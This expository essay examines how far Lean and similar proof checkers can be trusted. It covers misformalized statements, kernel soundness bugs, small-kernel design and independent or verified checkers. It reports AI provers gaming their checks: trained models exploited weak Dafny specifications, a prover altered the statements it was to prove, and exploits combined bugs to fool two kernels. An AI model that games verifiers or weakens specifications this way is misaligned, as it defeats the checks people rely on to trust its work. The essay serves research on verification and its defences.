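The most prominent dispute over a formal statement began on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The problem is whether a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite at some point. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

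The Lean code is in OpenAI's public repository *NavierStokesAndEuler*. Its main theorem is that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. A second theorem covers flows that repeat in space.

Some experts object that OpenAI proved the wrong theorem about the Navier-Stokes equations. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that the official problem from 2000 allows an external force, so OpenAI solved it as written. But most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method depends on a contrived force and can't be extended to that case. The Lean statement matches an option in the official text, so it is not a misformalization. The official text was looser than what most specialists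 had in mind, and a system built to solve the problem as written solved the looser version.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a different objection. OpenAI described the code as a formalization of the results in the paper it published alongside, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two don't match. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution in terms of m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code uses m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the pressure by a different argument. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the paper's own argument is correct.

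A much simpler example shows how this can happen. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true theorem, that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The false proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only the verdict might have concluded that the original proof was right.

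Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. The Lean proof succeeded with the weaker bound, so the theorem doesn't depend on the stronger one. The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a forced flow can blow up, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma has to check it in the ordinary way.

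### A theorem about translation, and its limits

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation is in general. It concerns texts that define a number which may not exist. Take a list p₀, p₁, p₂, … of all polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x_k, where k is at least 9. For a given position e in the list, let n_e be the smallest natural number n for which the equation

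p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. For some values of e there is no such n, so n_e is undefined. The theorem is that no algorithm can determine for every e whether n_e exists, even if it could solve the halting problem (whether a given program will ever stop). The proof encodes the behavior of programs in the polynomials, so that n_e exists exactly when a corresponding program runs forever on some input. A second theorem extends the result to definitions of arbitrarily greater difficulty.

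Lean may not flag a reference to a number that doesn't exist. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no n_e. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n_e to 0 without warning, and Lean will accept proofs about it.

Bastounis and colleagues call faithful translation by AI "harder than any computational problem", but their precise result covers only a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with the verdict that none exists. The theorem does not apply to a translator that can give up. Such a translator could require a proof that n_e exists before using it. It would then never make this particular mistake, but it would fail on some meaningful texts. Kernels have a similar limitation, since they reject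 or run forever on some valid proofs.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often translators make mistakes in practice, or whether any particular statement is faithful. It applies equally to a person who follows a fixed procedure. Bastounis and colleagues found the mismatches in OpenAI's code by reading carefully with help from an AI system, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

### Buzzard's questions

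The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out four questions to ask when somebody claims that Lean has checked a proof, especially one written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, though the job may need a large one. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores.

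A person has to check that the formal statement matches the informal one. Buzzard gives a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this quickly, and nobody could prove the statement anyway.

Other mismatches pass the checker because the formal statement is true, though it isn't the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, so readers would be misled only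 if they assumed that Lean had checked the main result of every paper that came with Lean code.

It is much harder to tell whether a theorem statement is right when it rests on many new definitions. Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the statement means. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit into none of the infinite families on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and he thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

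A successful proof is good evidence against some errors in the definitions. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and a sound kernel would reject every proof. An unsound kernel could accept a proof of the false version. Even with a sound kernel, a successful proof gives no protection against a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless.

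Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an AI-written website's audit of its own 26 Lean files, using Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 descriptions on the site overstated what the files proved. This is one small site, and AI agents did the reading, so the count could be too high or too low. Still, the audit compares both routes on the same files, and every confirmed overclaim was in the site's descriptions of the proofs.

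### Programs that satisfy the wrong specification

In program verification, the specification serves as the theorem statement. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a correct verifier will accept a program that always returns an empty list, which is what GenProg produced. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A specification can also be vacuous, for example if it covers only inputs that are both positive and negative.

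Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained open-source models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks. In a new run, where the model could revise its work after seeing the verifier's feedback, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the tasks and the training method both changed between the runs, we can't tell how much of the 58.1% was due to weak specifications.

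The specifications in that experiment came with the tasks, so it shows only that models exploit weak specifications. There is less evidence that they write weak specifications themselves. Meituan's prover changed the Lean statements it was supposed to prove, and Ma and colleagues penalized models for weakening Dafny specifications, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly training teaches a model to weaken a specification it can edit.

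### The two routes compared

| | Wrong statement | Soundness bug |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Discrepancies in more than half of miniF2F's problems | Seven in Lean's kernel in summer 2026, with hardly any known honest victims |
| Visibility to a reader | Often clear to an expert, unless it depends on long definitions | Usually buried in a proof that nobody reads |
| Reach for an optimizer | An ordinary proof of the easier statement | Usually several unusual steps |
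| Spread | The affected theorem, if the statements are fixed | Potentially every theorem |
| Remedy | An expert checks each statement and its definitions | One repair protects all later proofs |

The two routes differ most in reach. Earlier we used b for the chance that an attempt is a false acceptance, and one in ten million was a plausible value for a rare bug. If a misformalization makes a theorem easy, b is the model's success rate on easy theorems, which might be 30% or more. The model can get a false acceptance by proving theorems as it was trained to do, without exploring or knowing anything about the checker.

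A soundness bug can do more total damage because one exploit can work on every problem. Suppose a developer trains a prover on 1,000 fixed statements, of which ten are wrong in a way that makes them easy. The model will probably prove all ten, which gives about ten false acceptances even with a perfect kernel. If the model finds a kernel exploit that works on every problem, there could be a thousand. On average, the wrong statements cause more false acceptances as long as the chance of finding such an exploit is below 1%. These numbers are invented, but nobody has shown that a model trained only to prove theorems has reached a kernel bug, while every carefully audited benchmark has contained bad statements.

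How easily a wrong theorem statement is noticed depends heavily on who checks it and how much there is to read. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built small Lean files that appear to prove falsehoods such as 2 + 2 = 5. Three of them change definitions or types. These pass Lean's kernel and a separate checker, and only someone who reads the statement and its definitions will notice the trick. That reading takes a minute in a tiny file but could take weeks for the classification of finite simple groups. Writing a statement can also be slow. Tan mentions that a team of expert mathematicians needed a month to translate the central theorem of one famous project into Lean.

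Errors in definitions can also spread further than the table suggests, because every later statement that uses a wrong definition will mean something other than what its readers think. A theorem with a misleading name is less serious. If the kernel is sound, the theorem is still true as stated, so later proofs that use it are valid. Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, could invalidate everything built on it, which is too pessimistic for theorems.

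### Who writes the statement?

The answer depends largely on whether the prover receives a fixed statement or also writes it. If a trusted person wrote the statement and its definitions, and the pipeline confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement, optimization pressure can't create new misformalizations. It can only reward proofs that exploit existing ones, though training may make a model better at exploiting them. For instance, the model could learn to check first whether the hypotheses contradict each other, which is a legitimate proof method but also a quick way to find vacuous problems in the training set.

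The problem is much worse if the model also writes the statement, because a theorem can be weakened in many ways and most of the weaker versions are easy to prove. Bastounis and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop in which the AI proposes a translation, Lean checks whether it compiles, and the AI revises it until it does. This loop does not favor a faithful statement over one that is easy to prove.

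Developers often add an AI judge to compare the two versions, but these judges have been unreliable. Ospanov and colleagues tested a translation model called Herald with 128 attempts per problem. An automated judge approved about 97% of its translations, but human reviewers found only about 66% correct, so roughly a third of the approved translations were wrong. Another translation model did better, with the judge approving 98% and human reviewers about 90%. If developers trained a translation model against a judge like this, the model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes just as a prover could learn to exploit a checker's bugs, and the judge's mistakes would be far easier to exploit.

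In 2026, Meta tried to translate 26 textbooks into Lean and announced 45,000 verified declarations. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the declarations were faithful to the books. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users soon disputed Meta's claims. Meta said it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but when Jack McCarthy examined that book, he could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error.

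Many projects fall between these extremes. A prover may have a fixed final theorem but write its own helper lemmas and definitions. This is safe if the final statement uses only trusted definitions, because a badly stated lemma can at worst fail to help prove the theorem. It is not safe if the final statement depends on definitions the AI wrote, as in Axiom's classification theorem, because the AI can then change what the theorem means without changing its wording.

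### Does the size of the kernel still matter?

When wrong statements are much more common than kernel bugs, shrinking the kernel barely lowers the total error rate. Suppose that 1% of accepted theorems have a misleading statement and one in a million relies on a soundness bug. Removing every bug from the kernel would reduce the total error rate from 1.0001% to 1%. For autoformalized textbooks, most benchmarks and programs with hastily written specifications, an extra week of work would be better spent on the statements than on the kernel.

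But those two error rates don't hold everywhere. For the most important theorems, experts can nearly eliminate the risk of a wrong statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that Mathlib already contains statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis that its maintainers have checked. A prover given one of these has no easier version to prove. If it searches hard and can't prove the theorem, it can get a proof accepted only through a flaw in the checking pipeline. If the scripts are sound, that flaw must be in the kernel or the software beneath it.

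The defenses are also separate. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* notes that nobody can fix a kernel bug by reviewing a dataset, or supply a missing hypothesis by restricting tactics. Reviewing statements takes mathematicians who understand the subject, while repairing a kernel takes programmers who understand the logic, so work on one need not take people away from the other.

Some of the best ways to test a theorem statement rely on the kernel. An auditor may prove that a definition has the expected properties, or that the hypotheses contradict each other. Rute recommended using AI to look for false and vacuous problems in this way. With an unsound kernel, an AI system could "prove" that a bad definition has every property the auditor asks for.

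Finally, the objection is weaker against a small trusted computing base than against a small kernel, because the base includes the definitions behind a statement. Axiom's theorem depends on 5,600 lines of definitions, about as many as the 5,000 lines in the small trusted base of our earlier example. Someone could start reducing the code that must be trusted in that proof by replacing those definitions with ones that human experts have already checked.

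## Does a smaller kernel leave fewer bugs to exploit?

When experts have checked a theorem's statement and the scripts around the checker are sound, a false acceptance must come from the kernel or the software beneath it. The traditional defense is to keep the kernel small. According to lecture slides from the ITP School (2023), a summer school on interactive theorem proving, a prover's reliability "increases dramatically if its correctness depends only on a small amount of code".

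A kernel can be small because it has few lines of code, few logical rules, or few features that need intricate bookkeeping. A kernel that is small by one of these measures may not be small by the others.

### How big are the kernels?

HOL Light's kernel is a single file. The copy in Debian Linux, *fusion.ml* (2012), has 671 lines, in a package with about 349,000 lines of code in the same family of languages. In *HOL Light*, pqnelson counted 672 lines in a 2016 version (396 of code, 148 of comments and 128 blank), so the file's length had hardly changed.

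Those few hundred lines implement ten primitive rules, according to a copy of a HOL Light manual mislabeled on ManualsOnline as the *Cambridge University Press 1.1 Time Clock User Manual*. One rule, MK_COMB, takes the theorems f = g and x = y and returns f(x) = g(y). Hurd (2011), in *necessity of the primitive inference rules*, believed that only one of HOL Light's rules was unnecessary, the one that gets t = v from t = u and u = v. To derive that rule, we apply MK_COMB to the function "t equals" and the equation u = v. The result is that "t = u" and "t = v" have the same truth value, and since t = u is a theorem, so is t = v.

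The only basic step in Metamath, another proof assistant, is to substitute expressions into a statement already accepted. Programmers have written checkers for it in a few hundred lines. But Metamath's logical rules are axioms in the database of proofs, so a user has to trust those axioms as well as the checker.

Lean's kernel is much larger, and nobody seems to know exactly how large. In *Trusted codebase size* (Dvořák and van Doorn, 2025), Dvořák asks how many lines of code a Lean user has to trust, and van Doorn tentatively guesses about 20,000. Van Doorn adds that the developers did not design the kernel to be as small as possible, and that its boundary with the rest of Lean is not entirely sharp.

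| System | Approximate size | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | 400 lines | The kernel file, without comments or blank lines |
| Metamath | A few hundred lines | The shortest checkers, without the axioms |
| Lean, official kernel | 20,000 lines | An estimate from 2025 |
| Lean, separate checkers | 6,000–8,000 lines | Whole programs, including code that displays terms |
| Rocq | 30,000 lines | The kernel in 2021, a third of it in C |

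These counts exclude compilers and operating systems. A line of OCaml also tends to do more than a line of C++, so only large differences are meaningful. The separate checkers for Lean can check all of Mathlib with less than half as much code as the official kernel, which suggests that a good part of the kernel's length is not essential to Lean's logic.

### Paulson's case for "honest toil"

Five days after Kumar published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, Paulson argued that Lean and Rocq have too much in their kernels. He borrowed Bertrand Russell's 1919 remark that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". He considers building data types and recursive functions into a kernel a way of postulating them, whereas Isabelle and the HOL provers construct them from a few axioms.

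Suppose someone wants to define the even numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and also contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. Let

F(X) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ X}.

Adding elements to X never removes any from F(X), so F is monotone. The developers prove once from the axioms that every monotone F has a smallest set X with F(X) = X. For this F, that set is the even numbers. A tool outside the kernel only has to prove that F is monotone and cite that theorem.

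Let F(X) be the set of all numbers that are not in X. No set satisfies F(X) = X, so assuming one exists would lead to a contradiction. This F isn't monotone, so the tool can't complete the proof, and the kernel never accepts the definition. Even a badly written tool can't get an invalid proof accepted, because the kernel checks each step.

Lean's kernel accepts a description of a data type and generates the matching induction principle itself. It must therefore reject every description that would lead to a contradiction. If the developers forget a necessary check, someone may be able to prove False.

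Recursive functions can also be handled outside the kernel. The tool first shows that the function's arguments keep getting smaller in a suitable sense, then proves by induction that a function with the desired equations exists. In Rocq, the kernel checks whether the function will stop, and an error in that check caused the bug with functions that call one another. Paulson notes that several other soundness bugs in Rocq came from pattern matching with recursive functions. A HOL prover can also do binary arithmetic using theorems it has already proved.

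### Did the bugs occur in the built-in features?

Paulson had heard only a rumor that nested data types caused the Lean bug, but de Moura confirmed it two days later. A nested type mentions itself inside another type, such as a tree that consists of a list of smaller trees. To handle a nested type like this, Lean's kernel makes a private copy of the list type specialized to trees, checks the copy together with the tree type, and translates the result back. The phantom parameters disappeared while the kernel was making such a copy.

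The following table lists the seven soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in the summer of 2026, grouped by feature. The information comes mostly from the release notes in The Lean Language Reference.

| Feature of Lean's kernel | Bugs | Does HOL Light's kernel have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nested data types | Unchecked phantom parameters; clash between users' names and the kernel's own | No |
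| Extracting a component from a structure | "Not a proposition" as the answer in doubtful cases | No |
| Equality by computation | Answers that depended on the order of the questions | Only in a very simple form |
| Levels of types | Failure to recognize some possible propositions | No |
| Module system | One soundness fault | No |
| Checking of definitions | Free variables in opaque constants | Yes |

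Three of the seven bugs involve data types or structures, which Paulson would construct outside the kernel. The equality bug partly counts as a fourth, because the exploit used it to build a data type whose rules contradicted each other. The remaining three don't involve recursion, data types or arithmetic, so the table only partly supports Paulson's specific claim.

The seven bugs give more support to the general case for a small kernel, because six of them were in machinery that HOL Light's kernel either lacks or has only in a very simple form. The exception is the bug in opaque constants, since HOL Light's kernel must also reject a definition that contains free variables.

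The change from Lean 3 to Lean 4 comes closer to an experiment. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. When the developers rewrote most of Lean for version 4, they kept the C++ kernel but added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested data types, and a built-in way to extract components from structures. "Some soundness bugs crept in during the process," *Lean4Lean* says. All three additions were involved in proofs of False in 2026. Nested types and component extraction were involved in the bugs above, and fast arithmetic was involved in Hanson's false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

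This is good evidence that the additions introduced bugs, because Lean 3 is a much closer comparison than HOL Light. It is weaker evidence about how many bugs Lean 3 had, because nobody could search its kernel with 2026's AI systems while Lean 3 was in use.

The table has a similar weakness. If most of the kernel's code deals with data types, most of the bugs should be there even if that code is no worse than the rest. People also look for bugs where others have just found them, and nested types got a lot of attention after July. We therefore can't tell whether intricate features have more bugs per line or just more lines. Either way, removing those features from the kernel would have removed their bugs.

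### What it costs to keep features out

Paulson concedes that the work "really is like breaking rocks". Isabelle's developers have already done it for their own logic, but Lean's developers would have to start again in a different logic.

Doing arithmetic by proving theorems is also slow. Two 1,000-digit numbers have about 3,300 binary digits each, so multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes about 11 million products of single binary digits. A prover that did this with theorems would need at least one logical step for each product. A number library that works with 64 binary digits at a time needs only about 2,700 products, each a single machine instruction. The difference doesn't matter for most theorems, but it does for proofs that rely on heavy calculation.

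Lean's users are also making the kernel's workload much bigger. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. A simpler kernel that took ten times as long might be too slow for developers to run on every file, and any files they skipped would go unchecked.

Paulson wasn't sure why systems like Lean can't derive recursion from something more basic. One reason is that their types can contain calculations. Lean gives a list of length 2 + 2 the same type as a list of length 4 because the kernel can compute the sum. If 2 + 2 = 4 were only a theorem, users would have to cite it every time they converted between the two types. HOL's users don't have this problem because its types can't contain numbers in this way.

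Finally, a constructed data type has a complicated definition, so someone who reads a theorem about trees may find it hard to confirm that "tree" means what it should. HOL provers reduce this problem by proving the usual properties of the type, which the reader can check instead of the definition.

### Can the front end do the checking instead?

The phantom-parameter bug could be reached only through a metaprogram, so some people suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura rejected the idea as misguided, because soundness can't depend on an untrusted component to avoid building bad terms. An attacker could also bypass the front end by writing a compiled Lean file directly or changing the program's memory.

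If the front end is responsible for rejecting bad data types, it becomes part of the trusted computing base. Paulson's approach also moves work out of the kernel, but its front end stays untrusted because it only constructs data types from simpler ones, and the kernel checks the construction. Lean 3 did something similar by translating nested types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel.

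Paulson and de Moura disagree mainly about stored proof terms. Paulson considers them unnecessary overhead, since the LCF approach works without them. He also knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught a soundness error that got past a prover's kernel. De Moura considers it a major advantage that the kernel can check proof terms in its own process, where the program that wrote the proof can't interfere. In an LCF prover, the kernel normally shares its memory with all the tactics, and only the programming language protects it.

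De Moura's argument is stronger under optimization pressure. A prover that runs its own code in the same process as the kernel may not need a flaw in the logic to get a false proof accepted, and a kernel of 400 lines is no safer than one of 20,000 if other code can overwrite its memory. But a small kernel can also run in a separate process. Someone could record the steps of a HOL proof and recheck them elsewhere, and Lean could have a simpler kernel and still export its proof terms.

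Paulson's point about separate checkers was also out of date within two days. De Moura reported that nanoda, a separate checker, caught all the further mistakes Selsam had found by then. Nanoda was tested on mistakes that were already known, but the result shows that a separate checker can reject what the official kernel accepts.

### Lean's plan to simplify its kernel

Lean's developers want a simpler kernel, though they are not going to adopt HOL's logic. By October 2026, Arthur Adjedj had submitted several changes under what de Moura calls the kernel renovation plan, and was also working on even simpler kernels to make their specification easier to validate. The roadmap of the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, runs to February 2027 and doesn't list this work. In it, the organization promises easier rechecking, more checks inside the kernel and support for new external kernels.

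Lean may already have made one simplification. On December 3, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted that Lean's latest test build seems to have a "decidable, transitive definitional equality algorithm". Decidable means the algorithm always finishes with an answer, and transitive means that if it accepts a = b and b = c, it also accepts a = c.

Lean's kernel used to lack this second property, for a reason that involves two of its features. Lean regards any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. It also runs some recursive functions by unfolding a proof that they stop. Let

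- a be f(3) with an unknown proof that f stops,
- b be f(3) with a proof that is written out in full,
- c be the value of f(3), say 7.

The kernel accepts a = b because the two expressions differ only in their proofs. It accepts b = c by running the function. But when it checks a = c directly, it can't unfold the unknown proof, so evaluation gets stuck and the kernel rejects the equation.

The equality-cache bug arose because the kernel combined its stored answers despite this gap. Lean's developers fixed it in September by making the kernel store each answer separately. If the new algorithm really is transitive, combining answers would be safe, and future maintainers would have one less mistake to guard against.

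*Lean4Less* (Vaishnav, 2025) translates Lean's proofs into smaller theories. It adds explicit proofs for some of the equalities that Lean's kernel accepts without them, so the kernel that checks the result needs fewer rules. Vaishnav's main purpose is to make Lean's large library available to other provers, but the same method could let a simpler kernel check existing Lean proofs, though the translated proofs would be longer.

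For now, Lean's kernel is gaining checks. According to The Lean Language Reference, the September release has the kernel type-check the induction principles it generates for data types, where previously it trusted its own code to generate them correctly. The new check adds lines, but it can only reject declarations, so a mistake in it is unlikely to make the kernel accept anything false. Counting lines does not distinguish code that can cause a false acceptance from code that can only prevent one. The check is also a modest version of Paulson's proposal, since the kernel now treats part of its own output as untrusted.

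The renovation could introduce new bugs, so Breitner reviews Adjedj's changes and makes matching changes to a separate kernel that has a proof of consistency.

### What a small kernel still depends on

The bugs of 2026 were places where the program departed from Lean's logic, so simplifying the logic isn't meant to fix a flaw in it. Lean's type theory was already known to be consistent exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals (a common extra assumption) is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that the two systems also agree on every statement of second-order arithmetic, which covers numbers and sets of numbers.

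Some of those departures were in the software the kernel runs on. At the start of 2026, de Moura noted that the kernel and the runtime were the only parts of Lean still written in C or C++, languages in which memory errors are easy to make. The overflowing reference count was a bug in the runtime, and a 400-line kernel running on the same runtime could have had the same problem. According to The Lean Language Reference, kernels that didn't use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

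The number library is a similar case. Lean normally uses GMP, and versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases. Since September, users have had to override a check to build Lean with an older version. HOL Light can avoid such a library by calculating with theorems, but this is slower, as described above.

Suppose Lean's kernel has 20,000 lines and a proof can also reach 20,000 lines of runtime and library code (the second number is invented). Shrinking the kernel to 400 lines would then cut the exposed code by about half, from 40,000 lines to 20,400. Further work on the kernel would achieve almost nothing, and the developers would do better to work on the runtime.

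Hardware can also fail, and a memory error could in principle make the checker accept a proof it would otherwise reject. A model can't learn to produce random faults, but a processor that always got a particular calculation wrong would be as exploitable as faulty software.

### Has anybody looked as hard at the small kernels?

Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and both have better soundness records than Lean or Rocq. But a soundness record depends on how hard people have looked for bugs. In the earlier example, a year of intensive searching found about six of a kernel's ten bugs. One fiftieth of that effort would find 0.2 bugs on average, so the same kernel would probably have no known bugs. OpenAI's models, Claude and several experts all searched Lean's kernel in 2026, but nobody seems to have published a comparable search of HOL Light or Metamath.

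The best comparison with similar effort is the March search, in which Claude found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none that worked against Lean's official kernel. Rocq's kernel is only about one and a half times as large as Lean's, so size can't explain much of the difference. Rocq's greater age, its optional compilers and the way it checks recursive functions may all matter more. Claude may also have spent more of the 72-hour search on Rocq.

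HOL Light's kernel is so much smaller that size alone could explain its clean record. Seven bugs in 20,000 lines is about one per 2,900 lines. At that rate, a 396-line kernel would contain 0.14 bugs on average and have about an 87% chance of containing none. This is the strongest argument for a very small kernel, because it doesn't depend on HOL Light's author having been more careful than Lean's developers. It does require bugs to be equally common per line, though, and dense OCaml may have more of them per line than C++.

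A fairer test would be to run the same AI systems on HOL Light's kernel for the same number of hours. The file is 671 lines, short enough for a model to read in full. The case for small kernels would be much weaker if the search found several proofs of False. We would learn little about the quality of the code if it found none, because the search would probably find none even if the kernel had bugs at Lean's rate.

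## Can several independent checkers, or a verified one, do what smallness does?

Lean's developers can't cut their kernel to 400 lines without giving up features that users rely on. They can instead make a kernel bug less harmful by having separately written programs recheck each proof, or by proving that a checker is correct.

Both approaches start by having Lean export the definitions, statements and proof terms of a development to one file. Another program then reads the file and repeats the kernel's checks from the beginning. Nothing in the file runs, so a malicious metaprogram in the source can't interfere with the checker.

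The main independent checker for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. In October 2026, de Moura announced `lake check`, a command that exports a development and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs the kernels nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, as well as a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption instead of carrying on with a wrong answer.

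The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs many checkers on the same files. It had five checkers in February 2026 and 36 by December. *Round in progress* offers 140 valid exports and 97 invalid ones for download, so anyone can test a new checker. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all reject the 97 invalid files. Some of those files record past bugs, including the phantom-parameter bug, so a perfect score shows that the developers have fixed the mistakes they know about but is weaker evidence that no others remain.

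If a pipeline accepts only what every checker accepts, adding a checker can't create a false acceptance, but it can cause valid proofs to be rejected. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean rejects seven of the Arena's 150 valid files, including a Navier–Stokes development that the official kernel accepts in 11 minutes.

### How much does a second checker add?

A second checker is very effective against accidental errors. If an ordinary proof has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a bug in one checker, and the same chance of triggering an unrelated bug in another, it triggers both bugs about once in 10¹² attempts.

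Someone deliberately looking for an exploit needs each checker to have a bug that the search can find, and how likely those bugs are to be triggered by chance hardly matters. If each checker independently has a 30% chance of having such a bug, the chance that all k checkers have one is 0.3^k, which is 9% for two checkers and 2.7% for three.

Checkers may also share a bug. Let s be the chance that all of them share a reachable one, and u the chance that a given checker has a reachable bug of its own. The chance that a search can fool all k is then at most

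s + (1 − s) · u^k.

The table holds the risk from a single checker at 30% and varies how much of it is shared. The numbers are invented.

| Checkers | No shared bug | 2% chance of a shared bug | 20% chance of a shared bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 4.3% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 20% |

In the last column, the third and fourth checkers add almost nothing. In that case, a developer would gain more from one checker with a different design than from any number of similar ones.

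Lean4lean has the clearest example of a shared bug. Mario Carneiro wrote it in Lean and based it closely on the official C++ kernel. According to the Arena's page on it, lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation" and probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs. Its code for data types was a port of the official code and had the phantom-parameter bug too. Other checkers in the Arena are also related. For instance, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental variant of nanoda. We therefore can't put k = 36 into the formula.

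### Can one proof fool two different kernels?

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that an attacker can always combine two bugs. Combining them is difficult because each checker reads the whole file. If the file contained separate exploits for the official kernel and nanoda, each checker would reject the exploit aimed at the other.

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both the official kernel and nanoda by exploiting a different bug in each. The official kernel never checked one argument of a data type, so Kumar's proof could put any expression there. It used one that nanoda checked but wrongly accepted, because nanoda failed to verify a type name when extracting a component from a structure. When one kernel skips a check, an attacker can use the unchecked part to exploit a bug in another kernel. Hanson's exploit instead depended on the official kernel comparing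 two numbers incorrectly, so a second kernel that compared them correctly would have rejected the proof.

De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs.

Paulson's remark that he knew of no kernel error caught by a second checker is weak evidence against this, because honest users so rarely got a false proof past a kernel that there was almost nothing to catch.

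Nanoda caught all of Selsam's first six finds, which is better evidence, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence. Selsam was also searching the official kernel, and someone trying to beat both programs would look for different bugs. A fairer test would give an AI system the source code of both and ask for one file that both accept. Kumar's disproof comes closest to that test, and it succeeded against a version of nanoda that was a week old.

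### What con-leche's theorem establishes

Breitner recalls that Lean's developers were happy with several checkers for years, until AI models became very good at finding bugs. He thought the real fix was a verified checker, which comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only sound developments.

For his first attempt, on July 30, he asked Claude for a checker that would justify each of its steps in a small built-in proof system for set theory. Such a program needs no correctness proof of its own, because it produces evidence for every proof it accepts. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but constructing the evidence made it too slow for practical use.

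The attempt produced a useful tool that builds any Lean data type from five basic ones and proves that the result computes as it should. This is close to what Paulson wants from a small kernel, although Breitner built the tool to make checkers easier to verify.

Con-leche pays the cost of the reasoning once, in advance. Its theorem is that every environment, or record of definitions and theorems, that it accepts has a model in set theory. A model gives each type t a set [t] and each term e an element [e], such that

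- if e has type t, then [e] ∈ [t];
- if the checker treats e and e′ as equal, then [e] = [e′].

False becomes the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of False, that proof would have to be an element of a set that has no elements. Con-leche must also reject a file that declares False as an axiom, since no environment with that axiom has a model.

The theorem is about what con-leche accepts, not whether it follows Lean's official rules. If one of those rules were unsound, a checker that applied it without restriction could not satisfy the theorem. The proof therefore covers mistakes in the logic as well as in the code, provided the set theory is consistent.

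A program that rejected every file would also satisfy the theorem, so it matters that con-leche accepts all of Mathlib. According to de Moura, con-leche uses 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel to do this, and takes about 100 seconds on eight threads. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checks the proof.

### The slower route through lean4lean

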